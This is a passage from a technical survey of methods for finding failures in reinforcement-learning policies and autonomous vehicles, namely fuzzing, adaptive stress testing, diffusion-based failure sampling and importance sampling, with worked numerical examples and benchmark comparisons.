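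Random testing is therefore the natural baseline, though Kang and colleagues complain that many papers leave it out. Even random testing requires control over how a rollout starts, which standard simulator interfaces often do not provide. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that adds this control to common simulators and logs each rollout.

### Bayesian optimisation

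Random testing makes no use of earlier results. If one case left a margin of 8 m and a similar one left 2 m, a good next test probably lies further in the same direction. *Bayesian optimisation* uses such clues when each rollout is expensive. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of a smooth function, to the margins measured so far. For any untested case x, the process predicts a mean margin and a standard deviation, which is small near earlier tests and grows with distance from them. A common rule is to run next the case with the highest *expected improvement*:

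EI(x) = E[max(0, f* − f(x))],

where f* is the lowest margin found so far and f(x) is the unknown margin of the new case.

Suppose the lowest margin so far is 2 m. For a case close to that test, the model predicts a margin of 1.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. For a case in an unexplored part of the range, it predicts 3 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The expected improvement is 0.20 m for the nearby case and 0.40 m for the unexplored one, so the search runs the unexplored case, even though its predicted margin is larger. According to the model, that case has a 7% chance of failing, while the nearby one has almost none.

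Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, used Bayesian optimisation to search for failures in four simulated tasks, varying three to seven quantities in each. For a cart balancing a pole, they varied the four numbers that describe the starting state, the pole's mass and length, and the motor's force. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation converges on a single worst case, so they removed the area around each failure from the search. With 200 rollouts per search, they found an average of 174 failures for the cart, 80 for a pendulum, and about 41 each for a two-legged walker and a lunar lander.

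We can't tell much from these counts about how well the search works, because Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta do not compare it with random testing. When 174 of 200 cases fail, almost any method would find failures.

A specification can combine several conditions. Suppose a lander must not tilt below −0.5 when it is less than 5 m above the ground. It violates this rule only if both height − 5 and angle + 0.5 are negative, so the margin is the larger of the two. An upright lander at a height of 1 m has a margin of +0.5. Adding the two numbers instead gives −3.5, which counts this safe state as a violation. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's worked example adds them after putting the variables on a common scale, but the sum can still be negative when only one of the numbers is.

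The larger of two smooth functions usually has a kink where they cross, and a Gaussian process fits kinks badly. Fitting a separate process to each condition avoids this problem. According to Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018) showed that this finds more failures than fitting one process to the combined margin.

The margin must still vary smoothly with the test case, and for legged robots it often does not. The number of tests needed for a good fit also grows quickly with the number of quantities varied. Seven quantities are manageable, but a traffic scene can have dozens.

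### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* comes from software testing, where a program makes many random changes to valid inputs and watches for a crash. A fuzzer for policies keeps a pool of promising test cases and mutates them. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, works as follows:

1. The program draws test cases at random and runs the policy on each, once as drawn and once with a small change. The difference in total reward is the case's *sensitivity*.
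2. It picks a case from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and mutates it.
3. It runs the policy on the mutated case and records any failure.
4. If the policy did not fail, the program adds the mutated case to the pool if it earned less reward than the original or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.

The test for unfamiliar sequences is called *coverage guidance*. It estimates how likely a new sequence is, given the earlier ones, using two statistical models that are each a mixture of bell curves. Pang and colleagues reported finding more failures with this guidance.

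Mazouni and Gotlieb could not confirm that. They found serious bugs in the original code. On one task, for example, the pool stored the final states of rollouts instead of their starting states. After they fixed the bugs, a version without coverage guidance found more failures on three of the four original tasks in the same amount of time.

They then rewrote the method from scratch and gave each version 5,000 tests on seven tasks, so that speed would not affect the comparison. The version without coverage guidance still found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more in CARLA. Coverage guidance more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow. Trying twenty different settings for the guidance made little difference. Fuzzing itself was more useful than the guidance, since both versions beat random testing on six of the seven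 tasks and tied with it on the lunar lander.

Later fuzzers look for novelty in other ways. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, present CureFuzz, which uses two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on every state the policy visits. For a state s, the novelty is the squared difference between their outputs:

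E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

The difference between the two networks' outputs shrinks for states the second network has often been trained on and stays large for new ones. CureFuzz averages this difference over a rollout to measure each case's novelty, then chooses cases to mutate by combining their novelty with their chance of causing a crash. He et al. report that CureFuzz found more failures, and more kinds of failure, than the original MDPFuzz.

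SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping a rollout early if it looks too similar to previous ones. During each rollout, a neural network compares the states so far with those from previous rollouts.

### Five fuzzers and random testing compared

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison of random testing and five fuzzers on equal terms. The fuzzers were MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, QDFuzz and one they call G-Model. QDFuzz searches for failures that differ in behaviour, and G-Model generates test cases with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication's findings.

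Each method was run five times on each of three tasks, with 12 hours per run on the same hardware. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the test case is its starting position. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground described by 15 numbers. In CARLA, the methods varied 63 numbers that describe the route, the weather and the traffic. The tested policies failed 1.1% of random tests in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. A "crash" can also mean running out of time, as when the car in MountainCar does not reach the top within 200 steps.

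The table gives the average number of valid crashes, with the share of all tests that produced one in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
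| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task. It found 2% more than random testing on MountainCar, 49% more on BipedalWalker, and an average of 85% more in CARLA, though its CARLA count varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean.

Random testing came second on both simpler tasks, mainly because it is fast. On BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000 tests, while SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400. In CARLA the simulator takes up most of the time, so every method ran between 1,900 and 2,400 tests. The choice of test cases mattered more there, and three of the five fuzzers beat random testing.

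The counts favour faster methods partly because of how Kang and colleagues define a unique crash. Any difference in the starting case or the path makes two crashes count as different, so 10,000 nearly identical falls count as 10,000 crashes. They therefore also grouped similar crashes into clusters. In one cluster from BipedalWalker the robot fell forwards at low speed, and in another it fell backwards. The next table gives the average number of clusters, first for the starting conditions and then for the behaviour that followed. The lowest possible value is two, because the clustering method cannot evaluate a single cluster.

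| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

SeqDivFuzz found crashes from more varied starting conditions on the two simpler tasks, which partly supports Kang and colleagues' conclusion that it finds more varied crashes. But on BipedalWalker those starting conditions led to only two kinds of fall, while random testing found about 16. In CARLA, SeqDivFuzz ranked second on both measures, and MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the least varied behaviour.

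To measure how quickly each method found crashes, Kang and colleagues plotted the number of crashes found against time and calculated the area under the curve. If two methods find the same number of crashes, the one that finds them earlier has the larger area.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 35,330 | 48,439 | 937 |
| MDPFuzz | 38,280 | 77,815 | 1,622 |
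| CureFuzz | 943 | 1,474 | 814 |
| G-Model | 7,246 | 6,627 | 1,137 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 3,610 | 119 | 393 |
| QDFuzz | 36,556 | 54,275 | 993 |

MDPFuzz again led on every task. QDFuzz beat random testing on BipedalWalker by this measure despite finding fewer crashes in total, so it must have found its crashes earlier.

However, the areas for CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz on the simpler tasks look too small, apparently because they were calculated only up to the time each method stopped. On BipedalWalker, both methods ran out of cases to mutate within eight hours. CureFuzz had found 1,000 crashes by then, and keeping that total for the last four hours would by itself add 4,000 to the area.

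CureFuzz's poor result here may differ from what He and colleagues found because they compared it with the original, slower version of MDPFuzz. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz also started every run with 1,000 cases and found exactly 1,000 crashes, which suggests that it discards each starting case after one crash. That would limit the number of crashes it can find, however good its guidance is.

The starting cases that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast fuzzer such as MDPFuzz with one that looks for variety, such as QDFuzz. This seems sensible when collecting failures for retraining or monitoring, which they also tested.

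### Starting with cases that look hard

Fuzzers such as MDPFuzz use reward to guide their search toward failures, but a well-trained policy may earn nearly the same reward everywhere. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead use the tester's knowledge of what makes a task hard. A pole is harder to balance if it starts with a larger tilt, and a lander is harder to control if it starts with a stronger push. Their method, Prior Random Testing, tries these harder cases first while spreading its tests over the whole range of starting conditions, because a policy may handle a hard case and fail an easier one.

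When only one quantity varies, each new test goes roughly to the point farthest from all earlier tests. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and the earlier tests were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that goes near 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest. This rule favours the ends of the range, where the hardest cases often are. If they are in the middle, the tester applies a formula that swaps the middle and the ends.

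Finding the farthest point is too slow when there are many quantities, so the program sets one at a time. It picks the quantity with the widest gap, sets its value, keeps only the earlier tests close to that value, and repeats for the remaining quantities. It never uses the results of earlier tests, so the tester can generate the whole list of tests in advance.

The policies that Lin and colleagues tested failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests, far fewer than the policies in Kang and colleagues' comparison. The table gives the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 runs. QD is the method that Kang and colleagues call QDFuzz.

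| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. Its lead over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant on Humanoid, a walking robot with 47 starting values.

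On Cart Pole, every successful rollout earned 500 points, so the reward could not guide the fuzzers' search. A robustness margin, such as how close the pole came to its maximum permitted tilt, might have helped. On Lunar Lander, the reward was misleading because it was low in a central region where the policy landed safely.

On Mountain Car, cases near the failures earned low rewards, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests to find a failure. But Lin and colleagues had first given it 2,000 random cases that the policy passed, which the count seems to exclude. Including them would bring the total to about 2,096, close to the 2,177 for random testing. Prior Random Testing did less well here than on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander because Lin and colleagues had treated a start at position −0.5 as the hardest, but the failures clustered near −0.3.

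These results measure only the time to the first failure, so they do not contradict MDPFuzz's success in finding thousands of failures. A tester who needs one failure from a policy that rarely fails could try hard cases first and then switch to a fuzzer.

### Searching where model checking finds nothing

A *model checker* is a program that calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state in a system with finitely many states. A walking robot has infinitely many, but a tester can group similar ones. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine such a calculation with a search:

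1. A clustering algorithm groups states from recorded rollouts, and the program estimates from the same recordings how often the policy moves from one group to another.
2. A neural network trained to predict future cost labels each group as safe or unsafe.
3. The model checker Storm calculates whether the policy reaches its goal without entering an unsafe group with at least the required probability. If not, it returns a path to an unsafe group.
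4. If Storm finds no violation, the search starts new rollouts from the states with the highest predicted cost. It alters states that resemble the recordings, to move the search towards less familiar ones, and so can change a state during a rollout as well as before it.

Le and colleagues ran the search even when Storm had already found violations. Storm found between 5 and 11 on each of three tasks. With 100 rollouts, the search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 on a navigation task, more than either of two rival methods. On a third task, choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient, a fuzzer called DRLFuzz found the most violations, but they were much closer to the recorded data than those the search found.

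Some of the 94 violations in the maze may be false alarms, because the search records a violation when the predicted cost passes a threshold, whether or not any harm occurs. The search also does not check whether the policy could ever reach the altered states.

Le and colleagues guarantee that the combined method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. They assume that every unsafe rollout either appears in the grouped model or starts in a group marked as high-risk, that the cost predictions are accurate to within a fixed error everywhere, and that unfamiliar states almost always register as uncertain. These are strong assumptions for a model built from a limited set of recordings, which may omit the transition that leads to a crash. The grouped model also misrepresents the policy. The action assigned to a group matched the policy's action in 83% of groups on the navigation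 task, but only 51% in the maze and 37% for insulin dosing.

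## Searching for sequences of disturbances that cause failure

Some failures happen only when a particular disturbance occurs at a particular moment, so a search over starting conditions alone will miss them. Other searches therefore choose a new disturbance at every time step. The disturbance might be a sensor error, a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next move.

The number of possible sequences is enormous. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) simulates a pedestrian crossing the road in front of a car. Each step has six disturbances and a rollout lasts up to 50 steps, so a sequence can contain 300 numbers. Even if each number had only two possible values, there would be about 10⁹⁰ sequences.

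The number of rollouts that random testing needs depends only on how often a random sequence causes a failure, not on how many sequences are possible. But a failure that needs several suitable disturbances in a row is rare. Suppose the car's distance sensor makes an independent error at every reading instead of one constant error per rollout. At 50 readings a second, the car takes readings 26.0, 25.6, 25.2 and 24.8 m from the wall. It brakes at the first reading of 26 m or less, and it crashes if it passes 25 m without braking. A crash therefore needs errors above 0, 0.4 and 0.8 m at three consecutive readings. If the errors have the same standard deviation as before, 0.5 m, the car crashes in about one rollout in 230, compared with one in 44 for a constant error.

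In realistic tests, random sampling can be far less likely to find a failure. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car with noisy sensors crossing an intersection. When another vehicle approached on the same road as the car, 707 million random rollouts produced only 1,028 collisions. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, needed two billion rollouts of a simulated lunar lander to collect about 1,100 failures, which would have taken 520 days on a single processor core.

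### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* trains a second agent to choose the disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use it to look for the most likely failure, because a tester with enough freedom can nearly always cause some failure. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into the lane too late for anyone to react. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, the problem is to

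maximise ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) subject to the rollout ending in a failure,

where p comes from the disturbance model.

This becomes a reinforcement-learning problem if the simulator and the policy under test together serve as the agent's environment, and each disturbance is one of its actions. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe a reward with three cases. Without its optional extras, it is:

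- 0 if the rollout ends in a failure
- −α − βd if the rollout ends without one
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every other step

Here d measures how far the rollout was from a failure, such as the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. The constant α is a large penalty, and β is the weight on d.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas the probability of a sequence is a product. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the failing rollout with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. In the car example, an error of e metres contributes −2e², leaving out a constant. Errors just above 0, 0.4 and 0.8 m give a total of −1.6, and three errors of 1 m give −6. Both sequences cause a crash, but the first is about 80 times as likely.

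The car example also shows why α has to be large. With no disturbance, the car stops 1 m from the wall. If the penalty for not crashing were only that distance, the agent would score −1 for doing nothing and −1.6 for the most likely crash, so it would learn to do nothing. With α = 100, doing nothing scores −101. Koren and colleagues set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000 for a neural network that balances a pole on a cart while the agent pushes the cart.

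In the pedestrian example, training repeats this loop:

1. The program draws the starting positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian at random.
2. The agent chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.
3. The simulator applies these disturbances and the car's controller responds. The simulator then reports whether there was a collision, and the program calculates the reward.
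4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there is a collision or the 50 time steps are over.
5. After a batch of rollouts, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make disturbances that led to high total reward more probable.

Early in training, almost no rollouts end in a collision, and the distance penalty teaches the agent to move the pedestrian closer to the car. Once collisions occur, the agent can improve its reward only by causing them with more likely disturbances. Because the starting conditions vary, a single trained agent covers their whole range.

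Koren and Kochenderfer replace the log-probability with each disturbance's distance from the average, measured roughly in standard deviations. This can change which sequence the agent chooses. Under a normal distribution, four disturbances of 1.5 standard deviations are together more likely than a single disturbance of 4. But their distances add up to 6, so the agent would choose the single large disturbance.

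Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. But it does not limit the total probability of failure, because there may be a vast number of other failures. The search can also settle on a failure that is the most likely of its kind but not the most likely overall.

### Testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

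Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They received it as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so their agent chose only the seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step. Because the same seeds always produce the same rollout, the agent could return to an earlier moment by replaying them.

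The agent used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which stores the seed sequences tried so far as a branching tree. At each branch it chooses the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the branch and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. From the end of the stored branch, random seeds complete the rollout, and its reward updates Q along the path.

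The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, using the same limits of 500 and 100 feet as the earlier aviation example. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to the first warning, and one aircraft then started its climb from below the other. Nobody knows whether a near-collision was impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search missed it.

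Lee and colleagues also describe a version that compares two systems. It runs the new system in one simulator and an older system in another, using the same seeds, and rewards the agent when only the new system fails. This avoids most cases where no system could have prevented the failure. However, the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two simulations diverge, so the older system may sometimes face an easier encounter.

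### Unavoidable, repeated and unrealistic failures

The reward doesn't depend on who caused a failure, and once the agent has found a reliable way to cause one, the reward gives it little incentive to look for a different one. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows both problems in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that the standard method returned, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

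Their remedy for unavoidable failures uses *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules that define a safe distance and how a car should respond when it gets closer than that. For a car approaching a wall with no reaction delay, the safe distance is its stopping distance. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen share of time steps. In a test with one pedestrian, the car was not at fault in most collisions found with the standard reward. With the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. In one of these collisions, sensor noise kept the car from stopping when the pedestrian walked out in front of it. However, the rules determine whether the car was to blame, not whether it could have prevented the crash.

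To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues add a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones. To measure how much two rollouts differ, the program divides their paths into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. With this addition and the same amount of searching, the 25 failures included 4 in which the leading car did not brake enough for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. The measure compares only paths, so it can also reward the same mistake in a different place.

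A third problem is that an agent which controls another vehicle at every step can make it move unrealistically. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, report that ships in such tests made abrupt turns or kept steering towards their target. Their agent instead chooses a ship's next waypoint only when the ship reaches the current one, and each new waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination. An earlier version that controlled a single ship found near-collisions but no collisions. The new version can control several ships, and the avoidance system they tested can respond to only one at a time.

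### Sampling from the failure distribution

The most likely failure can be a poor guide to the rest. A disturbed pendulum, for example, can fall to the left or the right, and a search for one failure finds only one side. Delecki and colleagues instead draw samples from the *failure distribution*. For a whole sequence of disturbances x, it is

p*(x) ∝ 1[failure] · p(x),

where 1[failure] is 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Among failing sequences, those that are more likely under the disturbance model also appear more often in the samples.

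For the car with a constant sensor error, this distribution is the part of the normal curve above 1 m. The average error among failures is 1.19 m, and about 6% of failures involve an error above 1.5 m.

Random testing would produce samples from this distribution, but very slowly. Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model to produce them faster. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the training program has added to examples, so it can turn pure noise into a new example. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances, and the model also receives the robustness margin that the new sequence should produce. Their method, diffusion-based failure sampling or DiFS, works as follows:

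1. The program draws sequences from the disturbance model, runs them and trains the diffusion model on the sequences and their margins.
2. It sets a threshold so that the least safe 30% or 50% of the sequences lie below it.
3. It asks the diffusion model for new sequences with margins between this threshold and failure.
4. It runs them, measures their real margins, calculates a new threshold and adds the results to the stored data.
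5. It retrains the model on the least safe stored sequences and returns to step 3, until the threshold reaches the failure level.

This cycle uses the disturbance model only in the first batch. Later rounds select sequences by their margin alone, so the final samples are not guaranteed to be as likely as real failures. Delecki and colleagues therefore compared the samples with 1,000 failures from random testing on each of five problems. *Coverage* is the share of these failures with at least one generated sample nearby. The table gives the results for the lunar lander and for a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, with disturbances of 400 and 1,200 numbers respectively. The cross-entropy method, an older alternative, repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the failures.

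| Method | Lander: failures | Lander: coverage | F-16: failures | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 0.88 | 69% | 0.98 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 | 41% | 0.002 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | – | 42% | 0.34 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing caused failures more often than DiFS, but those failures covered almost none of the variety. On the F-16, its results varied so much between runs that it probably caused failures nearly every time in two of the five runs and never in the other three. Adaptive stress testing looks for only one failure, so low coverage does not mean it failed at its task.

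DiFS assumes a fixed starting state. Wang and colleagues remove this limit by also giving the diffusion model the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. They train a separate model for each road from which the other vehicle can approach. Training the model for the road with the rarest collisions took 16 hours on one graphics card. Random testing of all four roads had taken three weeks on a computer cluster.

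### Tilting a trained model towards failure

DiFS has to retrain its diffusion model for every specification. DiffTilt, which Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) present in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, trains one only once per system. The model learns to generate an input sequence x together with the system's response y. A second, smaller network learns a score S, which is higher the closer a rollout comes to violating the specification. The search then samples from

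p_β(x, y) ∝ p(x, y) e^(βS(x, y)).

This is called *exponential tilting*, and a larger β shifts the samples more strongly towards high scores.

For the car with a constant sensor error, let S be the margin with its sign reversed, e − 1. Tilting then moves the average error from 0 to β/4 metres and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With β = 4, the average error is 1 m, so half of the samples crash, compared with 2.3% without tilting. With β = 8, nearly 98% crash, but the average error is 2 m, far more than in a typical crash. With a stronger tilt, we find failures faster, but they are less realistic.

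Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting raises the share of failures exactly when the average of e^(βS) is higher for failures than for other rollouts. The score therefore only needs to rank failures higher on the whole. They also warn that a strong tilt can magnify errors in the diffusion model.

In each round, the score steers the diffusion model as it generates a set of candidates. The program picks one, favouring high scores, and runs its inputs in the real simulator. If the rollout doesn't fail, its result improves the score for the next round. The simulator confirms every failure, so errors in the predicted response can lead to wasted tests but not false failures.

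Khandait and colleagues got mixed results when they compared DiffTilt with FReaK, which fits a simpler model to the system and calculates inputs that should violate the specification. On an automatic transmission, FReaK found violations of all ten specifications in every run, within nine rollouts on average. DiffTilt never found violations of three of them. Two of these concerned gear changes, where many different inputs produce the same margin, so the score gives the search no direction.

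DiffTilt did better on one specification, which required five cars in a line to stay a minimum distance apart. It found a violation in every run, after 10 to 18 rollouts on average, compared with 110 for FReaK. However, these counts exclude the 4,000 examples of inputs and responses used to train the diffusion model. Collecting those examples is easier to justify when a tester has many specifications to check on the same system.

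In the third test, a truck with a trailer had to reach a parking position, and reaching it counted as the "failure". DiffTilt reached the position in every run of all six versions, while FReaK often didn't in four of them. But DiffTilt's score also measured progress towards the goal, which FReaK could not use, so the result doesn't show that tilting alone caused the difference.

### A commercial trucking planner

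Most tests of these methods have used simple controllers. But in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Torc Robotics applied adaptive stress testing and DiFS to the planning software of a commercial autonomous truck. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane, and the tester adds an error to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position at every step. A failure is a collision between the two vehicles.

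With random errors, the planner had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which took 26 hours. A simple driver model common in academic tests crashed in 40% of episodes. The planner's true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 670 episodes at 95% confidence, but random testing had found no collisions for an engineer to study.

Each of the other methods trained on 1,000 episodes and then ran 300 more for evaluation:

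| Method | Episodes | Collisions | Average log-probability | Severity | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 165 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 115 | $0.52 |

Severity is the square of the truck's speed relative to the other vehicle at impact. The log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all steps up to the collision.

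Neither collision rate measures how often the truck would crash in use, because both methods choose errors that make collisions more likely. Adaptive stress testing produced far more collisions than DiFS, with about a twentieth of the computation for each, but through much less likely errors. The average log-probabilities differ by almost 1,400, which corresponds to a factor of about e¹⁴⁰⁰ in probability. Episode length also affects these averages, but a gap this large means that DiFS found errors that were much more likely to occur. Warner and colleagues describe them as about as likely as those in random testing.

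The settings of adaptive stress testing strongly affected this balance. In trials of 300 episodes, increasing the penalty α for an episode without a collision from 500 to 10,000 raised the share of episodes with a collision from 45% to 96%, but lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 reduced the share with a collision to 3%.

The agent's collisions also followed much the same pattern. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 m closer or farther away without retraining the agent, all 100 episodes at each distance ended in a collision, so the pattern apparently works across similar situations. A cut-in collision needed only errors to the left, but the agent often added errors to the right first.

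DiFS caused nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues class four of the collisions as physically unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its maximum of 7 m/s² to prevent them. They attribute the other five to the planner.

This braking test can also count a collision as unavoidable when the planner reacted too late. If the car is still cruising at 20 m/s when it is 24 m from the wall, it needs to slow by 8.3 m/s², which is more than its brakes can manage, but it could have stopped by braking at 26 m. In the truck's collisions, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. Earlier action might have prevented some of the four collisions, and a test that looks for the first unsafe decision could show whether it would have.

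### What the truck's noise model represents

Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's real sensor errors. Such errors have complicated, skewed distributions that are expensive to measure and differ between sensors. They instead used a normal distribution with an average error of zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance. Along the road, it is

σ = 0.02x + 1

metres, where x is the distance to the other vehicle. At 50 m, the standard deviation is 2 m.

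They treat this distribution as an upper limit on the allowed sensor error. If the real sensors are more accurate, the truck should be at least as safe as in the tests. The failures therefore show what could happen with sensors that only just meet the requirement, not that the present truck would make these errors. A collision that is likely under this model may be very unlikely on the road. Wang and colleagues likewise chose the noise level in their intersection tests to produce a reasonable number of failures.

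The limit restricts the typical size of an error, but a normal distribution allows errors of any size. It also treats errors at different steps as independent, whereas a badly aligned sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a whole journey. In the car example, a constant error causes about five times as many crashes as independent errors of the same typical size. A real sensor could therefore meet the requirement for σ and still be more dangerous than the noise in the tests. To prevent this, the requirement would also have to limit how long an error can persist.

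## Estimating how often a policy fails, and proving that it does not

Falsification can't measure how common failures are or prove that there are none. The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is random testing, which puts an upper limit on the rate even when it finds no failures.

### What clean trials rule out

If a policy fails with probability p, then n independent rollouts all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%:

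(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If the failure rate p were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be less than 5%. The bound is therefore the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0, so the bound is about 3/n.

SPiDR's ten clean trials on the Go1 rule out only failure rates above 26%. The 3/n shortcut gives 30% here because it is accurate only for large n. For the trucking planner's 2,000 clean episodes, it gives the limit already mentioned, one in 670 or 0.15%. A single failure would have raised that limit to 0.24%.

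*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million accident-free miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car is worth deploying, the company would need to drive it about 300 million miles without such an accident. It would have to repeat the test if it then retrained the policy.

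### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Suppose the car's deceleration varies from one rollout to the next, with a normal distribution that has a mean of 8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy still brakes 26 m from the wall, so the car crashes when the deceleration is below 400 / 52 = 7.69 m/s². The probability P of this is about 0.001. If the tester estimates P from N ordinary runs, the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by P) is

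√((1 − P) / (N P)).

A relative error of 10% takes about 96,000 runs, of which only about 100 end in a crash.

*Importance sampling* draws the conditions from another distribution q, the *proposal*, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability density of condition x under the disturbance model, then

P = ∫ 1[x fails] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[x fails] (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx.

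The last expression is an average over q. The tester can therefore draw N conditions from q, give each a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and calculate

P̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1[xᵢ fails].

This estimate is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure.

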